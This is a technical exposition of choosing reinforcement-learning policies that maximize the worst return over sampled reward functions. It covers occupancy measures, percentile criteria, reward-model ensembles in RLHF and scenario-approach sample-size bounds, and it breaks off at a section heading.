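# Optimizing a policy against the worst of a finite sample of reward functions: scenario guarantees and reward-model ensembles

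## Choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. People have to write this function or infer it from human behaviour, and usually several candidates fit the evidence about equally well but recommend different actions. One cautious response is to draw a finite number of candidates from a probability distribution representing the uncertainty, then choose the behaviour whose worst outcome across the draws is best. The scenario approach, a theory from convex optimization, gives the number of draws needed for this choice to also do well under nearly all the reward functions that were not drawn. Developers of language models use a similar minimum over several learned rewards, but it is much less clear what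 that minimum guarantees.

### Return is linear in the occupancy measure

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses throughout. It has finite sets of states and actions, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

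Write that expectation as a sum over time steps, states and actions, and do the sum over time first:

return(π, r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σₛ,ₐ u(s, a) r(s, a) = uᵀr, where u(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The vector u is the policy's occupancy measure: how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair. Everything about the policy that matters for its return is in u, and the return is just the inner product of u with the reward vector. (Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, multiply u by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to one, which rescales every return by the same factor.)

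Not every nonnegative vector is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state have to balance the ways of getting there, so for every state s′

Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a), with u ≥ 0.

These flow constraints are linear, and every u that satisfies them corresponds to some policy. Let U be the set of these vectors. With a single known reward r, we can find the best policy by solving a linear program that maximizes uᵀr over U. Normalizing the solution u gives the policy π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σₐ′ u(s, a′). In states that the policy never visits, the action probabilities can be chosen arbitrarily.

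This form is convenient when the reward is uncertain. The dynamics alone determine U, so changing the reward hypothesis changes the objective but not the feasible set. If the dynamics are uncertain, the return of a fixed policy depends on them through the inverse of the matrix I − γP_π, where P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, so the return is no longer linear in the uncertain quantity. We therefore assume from here on that the dynamics are known and only the reward is random.

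The reward often has a simpler structure than a separate number for each state-action pair. Suppose r = Φw, where the matrix Φ lists q features of each state-action pair and w holds q weights. Then uᵀr = uᵀΦw = μᵀw, where μ = Φᵀu is the vector of feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Two policies with the same q feature expectations have the same return under every reward of this form, however many states there are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that this linear form is less restrictive than it looks, since the features can be arbitrarily complicated nonlinear functions of the state.

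### Where a distribution over rewards comes from

Demonstrations can provide a distribution over reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from an expert's actions, but these seldom single out one answer. In a small example from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir therefore start with a prior over reward functions and update it using the demonstrations. The likelihood of seeing the expert take action a in state s under reward R is proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)), where Q\* is the best return available after taking that action and α measures confidence in the expert's competence. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a normalizing constant that is hard to compute. Their Markov chain Monte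 Carlo algorithm avoids computing the constant by taking a random walk through reward functions and accepting or rejecting each step using only the ratio of two densities. This produces samples from the posterior, but no formula for it. Brown and colleagues mention another way to get a posterior, inverse reward design, in which the evidence is an imperfect reward function that a designer wrote by hand. That posterior is also typically available only through samples.

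With language models, the evidence about the reward is mostly comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt x and mark the better one, and a reward model is trained to score responses in a way that predicts their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The reward is typically wᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3. The reward is therefore still linear in features, but in practice training adjusts the whole network and not only w, so two separately trained reward models do not share their features.

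The reward model is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example responses. They then collect comparisons between the model's own responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now the policy, to score well. The prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action, usually with no further steps, so the return is the expected score. Maximizing this score alone tends to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers instead maximize E[r(x, y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π is from a reference policy π_ref, typically the fine-tuned model, and η sets the weight of this penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely run this sequence just once; developers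 keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

Fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood gives a single reward function, not a distribution. To represent uncertainty, one can put a prior on w and sample from the posterior, or train several reward models and use their disagreement as a proxy. The ensemble minimum takes the second approach, scoring each response by the lowest score any member gives it. The likelihood of comparison data depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The constant doesn't affect how a single reward function ranks policies, but it can change which of several reward functions is the worst case. Lowering one of them by a large enough constant makes it the worst case for every policy. Comparing returns across reward functions therefore requires choosing a common zero.

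### The percentile criterion

Let R now be the random reward. Each policy has a whole distribution of returns uᵀR, and choosing a policy means deciding which feature of that distribution to care about. Delage and Mannor proposed a percentile, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007):

maximize t over u in U and t in ℝ, subject to P(uᵀR ≥ t) ≥ 1 − ε.

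The constraint is a chance constraint, meaning that it must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The program chooses a policy to maximize t, where the policy's return must be at least t under all but a fraction ε of reward hypotheses. In finance, the optimal t for a fixed policy is called value at risk.

The probability here is over reward functions only. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes internal uncertainty, which is the randomness of a single run in a known environment, from parametric uncertainty, which is not knowing the environment or its rewards. Return here is an expectation that already averages over internal uncertainty, so a policy that meets the criterion can still do badly in a single run, even under a reward function that gives it a high expected return.

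Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, give a practical reason for wanting t as well as the policy. If the guaranteed return t is too low, whoever is responsible can collect more data or try another method before deploying the policy. They regard choosing a small ε, such as 0.05, as common practice. Setting ε = 0.5 would maximize the median return.

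The obvious alternative is to maximize the mean return, which is easy because return is linear in the reward, so E[uᵀR] = uᵀE[R]. Ramachandran and Amir use this to show that the policy with the best expected return is the ordinary optimal policy for the average reward function. The spread of the posterior therefore has no effect on which policy is chosen, and that policy can be disastrous under a tenth of the hypotheses.

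The other extreme is to optimize for the worst case over all possible rewards, which is the percentile criterion with ε = 0. This requires only a list of possible rewards, not their probabilities, but the answer depends entirely on that list. If the rewards are Gaussian, every reward vector is possible, and the worst return of every policy is minus infinity. Even with bounded rewards, the resulting policy can be extremely cautious. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that will not cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava.

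A toy example shows how the criteria can select different policies. Suppose a shortcut over that floor has return 10 under 97% of the reward distribution and −100 under the other 3%, while a detour has return 6 under all of it. The shortcut has the higher mean, 6.7 against 6, but the detour has the better worst case. The percentile criterion selects the shortcut at ε = 0.05, with t = 10, and the detour at ε = 0.01. If the bad outcome were −10,000 instead of −100, the detour would have the higher mean, but the percentile criterion at ε = 0.05 would still select the shortcut with t = 10, because t does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are. The usual way to fix this defect is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst ε fraction.

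### Why the problem is hard, and the Gaussian exception

In the journal version of their work, *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), Delage and Mannor proved that optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard for general uncertainty, even when the transition probabilities are known and only the reward is random. So unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

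The difficulty arises because the chance constraint does not define a convex set. For example, two policies may each achieve a return of at least t except on a set of reward functions with probability ε. If these sets are disjoint, and each policy falls far below t on its own set but only narrowly exceeds t elsewhere, then averaging their occupancy measures gives a valid policy that falls short on both sets, with total probability 2ε. The path between two acceptable policies can therefore pass through unacceptable ones, so a local search may stop at a poor solution with no sign that a better one exists.

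With a finite list of equally likely hypotheses, the problem is to choose which ones to discard. For 100 hypotheses and ε = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to discard five, and each leaves an ordinary linear program. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) handles such finite distributions with mixed-integer programming, using a yes-or-no variable for whether to discard each hypothesis. Solvers are much faster than trying every subset, but their worst-case running time is still exponential.

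There is one important case where none of this happens. If R is Gaussian with mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ, then uᵀR is a Gaussian number with mean r̄ᵀu and standard deviation ‖Σ^½u‖, the Euclidean length of Σ^½u. Its ε-percentile has a formula, and Delage and Mannor's program becomes

maximize r̄ᵀu − z ‖Σ^½u‖

subject to Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a) for every s′, and u ≥ 0.

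Here z is the standard normal quantile at 1 − ε, about 1.64 for ε = 0.05 and 2.33 for ε = 0.01. For ε below one half, z is positive, the objective is concave, and the problem is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time. With q features and Gaussian weights of mean w̄ and covariance Σ_w, the objective is μᵀw̄ − z √(μᵀΣ_wμ).

The policy is therefore penalized for uncertainty in proportion to how much it relies on uncertain rewards. *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) illustrates this with a machine that wears out over 50 states and whose costs should be kept low. Late in the machine's life, the options include one with mean cost 130 and variance 20 and another with mean cost 100 and variance 800. In a single choice between these two, the second is cheaper on average, but its cost has a 99%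 chance of staying below about 166, compared with 140 for the first. The second becomes preferable only when the tolerated probability of exceeding the bound, ε, is above roughly 0.10.

Under the same formula, randomizing can be worthwhile, which is never necessary for an agent with a single known reward. Suppose two actions each have mean return 10 and standard deviation 4, with independent errors. At ε = 0.05, the promised return is about 3.4 for either action alone. Splitting evenly between them cuts the standard deviation to 2.8 and raises the promised return to about 5.3, much as diversifying a portfolio reduces an investor's risk.

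Nguyen and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is normally distributed. They assume that only its mean and covariance are known, and require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution that shares them. The program keeps the same form, but κ = √((1 − ε)/ε) replaces z. This raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 4.36 at ε = 0.05, and from 2.33 to 9.95 at ε = 0.01. The margin is then so wide that the program may reject policies that are good under the actual distribution.

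Neither version suits the posteriors that inverse reinforcement learning produces. Ramachandran and Amir describe them as typically multimodal, with separate clusters of plausible rewards, and a mean and a covariance summarize such a shape poorly. However, one can draw reward functions from these posteriors, and each draw rᵢ adds a simple linear constraint, uᵀrᵢ ≥ t. The open question is how many draws are enough. For uncertain transition probabilities, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite an argument by Bertuccelli and colleagues that it takes a very large number of random draws to represent the posterior adequately. A guarantee for one chosen policy is a weaker requirement, because the draws need only rule out, with high confidence, a policy that would violate uᵀr ≥ t too often.

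## The program that maximizes the worst return over sampled rewards

### From a chance constraint to a linear program

The percentile criterion requires uᵀR ≥ t for all but a fraction ε of the reward distribution. The sampled program uses only N reward hypotheses r₁, …, r_N, independent draws from that distribution, but requires the inequality for every one of them:

maximize t over u and t, subject to

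uᵀrᵢ ≥ t for i = 1, …, N,

the flow constraints on u, and u ≥ 0.

The variable t keeps the problem linear even though the smallest of N linear returns is not itself a linear function. The first N constraints keep t at or below every sampled return, and maximizing t raises it to the lowest one, so t = minᵢ uᵀrᵢ at the solution. Campi and Calafiore, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, use the same extra variable to put min-max problems into this form. They call the sampled instances scenarios and the resulting problem a scenario program. Their theory applies when each sampled constraint is convex in the decision variables, which is true here because each one is linear.

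*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the same linear program for a complete list of the possible reward functions, where t is the exact worst-case return. When the list is a sample, t is only the worst return over the sampled reward functions, and one outside the sample can give the policy a lower return.

The program is easy to solve at moderate sizes. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 500 samples, it has 10,001 variables and 1,500 constraints, not counting u ≥ 0. If rewards are linear in q features, each sampled constraint becomes μᵀwᵢ ≥ t, and each sample can be stored as only q numbers.

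Campi and Calafiore also compare the sampled program with the two problems it stands in for, the full worst case and the percentile criterion. A policy that guards against every possible reward must satisfy the N sampled constraints and many more, so the sampled program's optimal value is always at least that of the full worst case. If the sampled solution also satisfies the chance constraint, it is feasible for the percentile problem, so its value is at most the percentile optimum.

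### What the solution looks like

The solver returns a guaranteed level t and an occupancy measure u. The policy that u describes may have to randomize. Grand-Clément's smallest example has one state, two actions and two reward hypotheses. Under the first hypothesis, the first action gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0. Under the second hypothesis, the rewards are swapped. Always taking the same action has a worst-case return of 0. Choosing each action with probability ½ gives an expected reward of ½ per step under both hypotheses, for a return of ½ · 1/(1 − γ).

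With a single known reward, randomization is never needed, because a linear objective reaches its maximum over U at a corner, and the corners of U are the deterministic policies. The minimum of several linear functions can peak between corners, but the amount of randomization is still limited. If k of the sampled constraints hold with equality at a corner solution of the program, counting constraints shows that u has at most |S| + k − 1 positive entries, where |S| is the number of states. Each state the policy visits has at least one positive entry, so a policy that visits every state randomizes in at most k − 1 of them.

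The best policy can also depend on the starting distribution, even in states the agent would reach anyway. Take two states A and B, two reward hypotheses, and a single step. In A, the better action gives a reward of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. In B, a safe action gives 0 under both, and a risky action gives −1 under the first and +1 under the second. An agent that always starts in B should choose the safe action. An agent that starts in A or B with equal probability should choose the risky action in B half the time. This raises its worst expected return from 0 to ¼, because the risky action gives +1 under the hypothesis where A gives nothing. This example is adapted from another of Grand-Clément's. Ordinary Markov decision processes always have a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but this program has to be solved again when the starting distribution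 changes.

Because return is linear in the reward, a policy whose return is at least t under every sampled reward also achieves at least t under every weighted average of the samples. Grand-Clément's duality result for convex sets of rewards implies that the optimal t equals the best achievable return under the least favourable weighted average, and that the sampled program's policy is optimal for that average. Maximizing the mean return weights all the samples equally, whereas the sampled program in effect puts weight only on the samples under which its policy's return is exactly t, often a small minority.

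The program also assumes that the agent learns nothing about the reward while it acts. In the example with one state and two actions, an agent that observed its first reward could identify the true hypothesis and take the right action from then on. With γ = 0.9, its return would be 9.5 instead of 5. The assumption is reasonable where nobody measures the true reward during deployment, and too pessimistic where the agent gets feedback.

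### Scenario methods that sample states or demonstrations

Several papers apply the scenario approach to reinforcement learning but sample something other than rewards, and their guarantees concern different questions. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, look for a single cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) under which an expert's observed behaviour is optimal. Optimality imposes one linear inequality for each state-action pair. There are infinitely many pairs when states and actions are continuous, so the method enforces the inequality only at N random pairs and solves for the weights of the cost function and an accompanying value function. With high probability over the draws, the expert is close to optimal under the recovered cost.

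In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026), each sample is a demonstration in which an expert faces a random situation and takes the best action under some unknown reward weights. Each demonstration adds the constraint that the fitted weights must also make that action optimal. With d weights and T demonstrations, the probability that the expert's action in a new situation is not optimal under the fitted weights is at most 2(d + ln(1/β))/T, with confidence 1 − β. For 10 weights, 1,000 demonstrations and β = 0.001, this is about 3.4%. This guarantee can be weak because many actions may be optimal under the fitted weights. In one of Fatemi and colleagues' examples, the fitted weights ignore one of the action's two components, so the expert's choice is always optimal but tied with infinitely many others. They use a different estimator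 to rule out such ties.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples whole tasks and holds the policy fixed, choosing only the guaranteed level of performance. The sampled max-min program samples reward functions and uses them to choose the policy before a new reward function is drawn. A bound on how often an inferred reward mispredicts an expert does not measure how well a policy performs when the inferred reward is wrong.

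### Rewards need a common zero and a common scale

Adding a constant cᵢ to every entry of rᵢ shifts every policy's return under rᵢ by cᵢ/(1 − γ), so the minimum over the samples depends on where each sampled reward has its zero.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) met this problem when they planned against the worst of a set of sampled rewards. They assume that a designer writes a reward function with certain training environments in mind, and that the agent then acts somewhere else. Given intended weights w, the likelihood of the written function is proportional to exp(α wᵀμ̃), where μ̃ holds the feature expectations of the behaviour that the function produces in training, and α measures trust in the designer. The normalizing constant depends on w and involves a planning problem for every function the designer might have written, so they approximate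 it. The posterior over w stays wide for features that never mattered in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had not thought of. A robot that maximizes the written reward drives through lava when that is the shortest route. Samples from the posterior include weights that penalize lava heavily, so the worst-case planner goes around it. This worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy numbers for each cell, although it did worse when the designer had based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. They acknowledge that the same planner would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

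Their appendix shows why the choice of zero matters. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions with feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both vectors leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged under every w. But the second action now scores 0 under every sample, so the worst-case planner takes it unless the first action is better under all the samples. Subtracting φ₁ instead makes the first action the default, so when the samples disagree about which action is better, the decision depends on the arbitrary choice of which vector to subtract.

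The solution is to measure every sampled reward relative to the same reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. Setting the initial state's features to zero makes staying put the default when the agent is very uncertain. Setting the average features of the training behaviour to zero makes the default something like that behaviour. The third option subtracts a measure of how much reward is available overall under each hypothesis. The training behaviour worked best in their preliminary comparison, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the best choice to vary by case. In the linear program, using a reference policy with occupancy measure u₀ changes the sampled constraints to (u − u₀)ᵀrᵢ ≥ t. Any constant added to rᵢ then cancels, and t is the smallest improvement over the reference policy across the samples.

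Another possible reference is the best policy for each sampled reward. The criterion is then minimax regret, which minimizes the most the agent can lose by not knowing the reward. Oh and Kim (2012) describe it in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the possible rewards fill a polytope. With N samples, it takes N linear programs to find the best return under each sample and one more to find the policy. Minimax regret can accept a policy with a low return under some sampled reward if no other policy does much better under that reward.

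The same appendix compares taking the minimum once over the whole trajectory, as in the sampled program, with taking it separately at every time step. The stepwise minimum is more conservative because a different sample can be the worst one at each step. It was also substantially more robust in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because a single minimum guards against every dangerous terrain only if one sample penalizes them all, while the stepwise minimum does so if each terrain is penalized by at least one sample. For instance, if each of ten unfamiliar terrains has an independent 50% chance of a heavy penalty in any sample, only about one sample in a thousand penalizes all ten. The drawback is that the stepwise score is generally not the return under any of the sampled rewards.

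The scale of each reward also matters. Multiplying rᵢ by 100 leaves its best policy unchanged, but makes its constraint dominate if returns under rᵢ are negative, and usually irrelevant if they are positive. Fatemi and colleagues allow only one representative of each set of weights that differ by a positive factor. This is enough to predict actions, which is their purpose, but it does not make returns comparable. One could reasonably fix either the length of w or the range of possible returns, and the two choices can give different worst cases. Comparison data contain information about scale if the noise in people's choices follows the Bradley–Terry model, because under that model doubling every reward difference makes choices more consistent.

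The zero is harder to fix, because comparisons leave it undetermined separately for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant C(x) to the rewards for each prompt x doesn't change the likelihood, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. If reward models settle on different constants, the minimum across them is meaningless. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 10 and 12. The first response has the higher minimum, 5 to 4. Subtracting 10 from both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but now the second response has the higher minimum, 2 to 0.

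Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. The penalty is smallest when the two scores sum to zero. In the example, the first model's scores become 0.5 and −0.5 and the second model's become −1 and 1, so the second response has the higher minimum, −0.5 compared with −1. A score of zero now corresponds roughly to the average response to that prompt in the preference data, which is similar to the training-behaviour reference that worked best in Lavaland. For prompts outside the data, whether the models still share a zero depends on how well they generalize. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as ratings of toxicity or factual accuracy, do not need the penalty because the labels already have a zero.

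### More samples make the policy more cautious

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route L has return 1 under every reward hypothesis, and route R has return 3 − c, where c is an uncertain penalty that exceeds 2 with probability 0.10. Taking R with probability x gives a return of 1 + x(2 − cᵢ) under sample i. The worst sample is the one with the highest penalty, so the program sets x = 1 if all the sampled penalties are below 2, and x = 0 if any is above.

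The program therefore picks R with probability 0.9ᴺ:

| Number of samples N | Probability of choosing R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Someone who tolerates a 15% risk prefers R, since its return falls below 1 only 10% of the time. For example, suppose c follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.87, which exceeds 2 about 10% of the time. The percentile criterion at ε = 0.15 then selects R, with a guarantee of about 1.35. With 50 samples, the program almost always selects L, with a guarantee of 1. The choices differ because the program solves a different problem, in which a single bad draw is enough to rule out a route, not because of an error about the distribution.

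Each extra draw adds a constraint, so t can only fall or stay the same. As the number of draws grows, t approaches the worst case over the whole distribution instead of the percentile optimum. For a fixed policy whose return is Gaussian, the lowest of 10 draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, close to the margin of 1.64 in the Gaussian program at ε = 0.05. The average distance below the mean rises to about 2.2 standard deviations with 50 draws, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

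How quickly the program approaches the worst case depends on the dimension of the space being sampled. Kamoutsi and colleagues find that the number of samples they need for their sampled program to match the fully robust one grows exponentially with the dimension of the state-action space. When rewards have many uncertain features, a sample of practical size may likewise miss combinations of weights much worse than any it contains, even if a sample of that size is enough to rule out route R in a simple problem.

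With only 5 samples, two people who run the same procedure on the two routes reach different decisions 48% of the time. The promised level is also less reliable when N is small. If R were the only route, a new cost would exceed the highest of N earlier draws with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 17% for N = 5 and 2% for N = 50. N therefore determines both how reliable the promised level is and how much risk the policy takes, although these are separate choices. To combine the reliability of 50 samples with a 15% tolerance for risk, the program has to ignore some of the worst draws, as k-of-N objectives do.

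## How many samples certify the policy

### A policy fixed before sampling

Suppose first that someone picks a policy and a level t before drawing any reward hypotheses. The violation probability V is the chance that a fresh draw of the reward gives the policy a return below t. If V is above ε, each draw has less than a 1 − ε chance of giving at least t, so N independent draws all do so with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below β requires

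N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = β = 0.05, certifying the policy takes 59 samples. If the policy reaches t under all 59 sampled rewards, then either it falls short of t under at most 5% of the reward distribution, or the sample was misleading in a way that happens less than 5% of the time.

The level t can also be set to the lowest of the N sampled returns. Then V exceeds ε only when no draw falls in the worst ε fraction of the policy's returns, which again has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. So 59 draws can certify a level for any one policy, provided the choice of policy did not depend on them.

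The tolerance ε is the fraction of reward hypotheses under which the policy may fall short, and β is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the certificate is wrong. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, point out that one could even draw the same scenario N times. Making β small adds relatively few samples because the required number depends only on the logarithm of β. Starting with both tolerances at 0.05, lowering β to 10⁻⁵ raises the count from 59 to 225, while lowering ε to 10⁻⁵ instead raises it to about 300,000.

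### Why optimizing against the samples needs more of them

The sampled program chooses its policy after seeing the draws, which invalidates the sample count. Suppose an agent can take a safe route, with return 6 under every reward hypothesis, or any of 1,000 risky routes. Each risky route has return 10 under 90% of the distribution and −100 under the other 10%, independently of the other routes. A given risky route avoids its bad outcome in all 59 samples with probability 0.9⁵⁹, about 0.2%. But the program compares all 1,000, and the chance that at least one avoids its bad outcome in every sample is 86%. The procedure therefore fails 86% of the time instead of the intended 5% at most, because whenever such routes exist, the program uses only them and reports a guaranteed return of t = 10, although V is at least 10%.

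For a finite list of M policies, a union bound fixes this. The chance that any policy on the list gets a level it violates too often is at most M(1 − ε)ᴺ, so ln(M/β) / −ln(1 − ε) samples are enough, or 194 for a list of 1,000. But the sampled program searches a continuum of randomized policies. For some infinite families, statistical learning theory can guarantee a bound for every policy at once by using the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of its complexity. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) instead bounds V only for the solution that the program returns, and requires only convexity.

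### Only a few samples can hold the solution in place

A sampled constraint is a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. In the reward program, a support constraint comes from a sampled reward that limits t, so some policy could achieve a higher t without it. Most sampled constraints are slack, and the program would return the same policy without them.

Calafiore and Campi prove that a convex program with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. Suppose there were d + 1, and let x\* be the solution with all of them in place. Removing the kth gives a better solution xₖ, which satisfies every constraint except possibly the kth. By convexity, so does every point on the line segment from x\* to xₖ. On each segment, pick the point at which the objective reaches some common value slightly better than at x\*. This gives d + 1 points in a flat space of d − 1 dimensions.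 By Radon's theorem, one can divide them into two groups whose convex hulls share a point z. Every point in the first group satisfies the constraints that belong to the second group, so z does too, because it is an average of first-group points. The same argument with the groups exchanged covers the remaining constraints. So z satisfies everything and beats x\*, which is impossible. (Calafiore and Campi do not cite Radon; they find z by working down one dimension at a time.)

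This limit already bounds the average violation. Draw N + 1 rewards, set each one aside in turn, and solve the program with the other N. The reward that was set aside can give the resulting policy a return below the promised level only if it is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1. Otherwise removing it would have left the solution unchanged, and that solution satisfied it. At most d of the N + 1 rewards can therefore cause a violation. The draws are interchangeable, so

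E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1).

With 10 variables, 199 samples bring the average violation down to 5%. Markov's inequality turns this average into a certificate for one particular sample, P(V > ε) ≤ d/(ε(N + 1)), but the certificate requires many samples. To keep this probability at or below the confidence parameter β, N has to be at least d/(εβ) − 1. For a linear program with two variables and ε = β = 0.01, Calafiore and Campi needed 19,999 samples. Lowering β to 10⁻⁵ would have required 20 million.

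### The exact bound

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, removed most of that cost with the bound

P(V > ε) ≤ C(N, d) (1 − ε)^(N−d),

where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d samples out of N. One can read this as a union bound over a finite list after all. Setting degenerate cases aside, the solution is always one that some d of the samples would have produced on their own, and there are C(N, d) such candidates. If a candidate violates more than an ε fraction of rewards, the chance that none of the other N − d samples exposes it is below (1 − ε)^(N−d). In the two-variable example, the requirement drops from 19,999 samples to 1,893.

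The final step came from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008). For every convex program with d variables,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i).

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of N draws land in a set of probability ε. For d = 1, it is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula for a fixed policy. The bound holds with equality when the problem is fully supported, meaning it has exactly d support constraints with probability one whenever there are at least d samples, so no smaller bound can hold for all convex programs. With this bound, the two-variable example needs 662 samples.

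The proof for fully supported problems starts with m samples, for any m ≥ d, and sorts the possible outcomes by which d samples are the support constraints. This gives C(m, d) groups, all equally likely because the samples are interchangeable. Consider the group in which the first d samples are the support constraints. It consists of the outcomes in which the solution to the first d samples alone already satisfies the other m − d. If that solution has violation probability α, the others all agree with it with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). Let F be the distribution of α. The group probabilities add up to one, so

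C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

These equations fix every moment of 1 − α. Only one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has those moments, and integration by parts confirms that it is F(α) = α^d, which depends on the problem only through d. The formula also shows that d samples alone give a weak guarantee. For d = 10, the median violation of a solution computed from 10 samples is 93%.

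Extra samples help by ruling out solutions with large α. Sort the outcomes of N samples in the same way, but count only those with α above ε:

P(V > ε) = C(N, d) ∫_ε^1 (1 − α)^(N−d) · d · α^(d−1) dα.

Repeated integration by parts turns this integral into the binomial sum. V therefore has a beta distribution with mean d/(N + 1), so the leave-one-out bound on the average was already exact for fully supported problems. The 2006 bound follows from replacing (1 − α) with its largest value, 1 − ε, and the probability that α exceeds ε with 1.

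Many problems are not fully supported. The smallest disk that contains a cloud of points has three variables, two for its centre and one for its radius, but two points are sometimes enough to determine it. For such cases, Campi and Garatti grow a ball around the solution until it touches d constraints, then repeat the argument with the ball in place of the point. The ball violates a new constraint at least as often as its centre does, so the bound also holds for the solution.

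Repeated samples cause another difficulty. The earlier example had one state, two actions and two mirror-image reward hypotheses. Once each hypothesis has appeared twice, removing any single sample leaves the solution unchanged, so there are no support constraints, even though the solution depends on both hypotheses. Campi and Garatti shift every constraint by a small random amount to separate the copies, prove the bound for the shifted problem, and then let the shifts shrink to zero.

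Their comparison of sample sizes for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵ includes these values:

| Tolerated violation ε | Samples, 2006 bound | Samples, 2008 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 579 | 285 |
| 0.05 | 1,344 | 581 |
| 0.01 | 8,675 | 2,942 |

The choice between the 2006 bound and the 2008 theorem can decide whether a sample certifies anything. Campi and Garatti fit the narrowest strip around 1,650 random points in the plane, a fully supported problem with three variables. The 2008 theorem gives a 10⁻⁵ chance that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution. The 2006 bound on the same probability is 48.4, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

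At ε = β = 0.05, the counts for small d are:

| Decision variables d | Samples N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 124 |
| 4 | 153 |
| 5 | 181 |

The second variable adds 34 samples and the fifth adds 28. For large d, each further variable adds a little more than 1/ε, or 20. Campi and colleagues give a formula that is easier to use, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), but it overstates the number of samples needed. They apply it to a min-max problem of the same form as the reward program, whose variables are two controller parameters and an upper bound on the worst-case output variance. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 5,206 samples, while the exact sum gives about 2,900.

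### Counting the dimension of a reward problem

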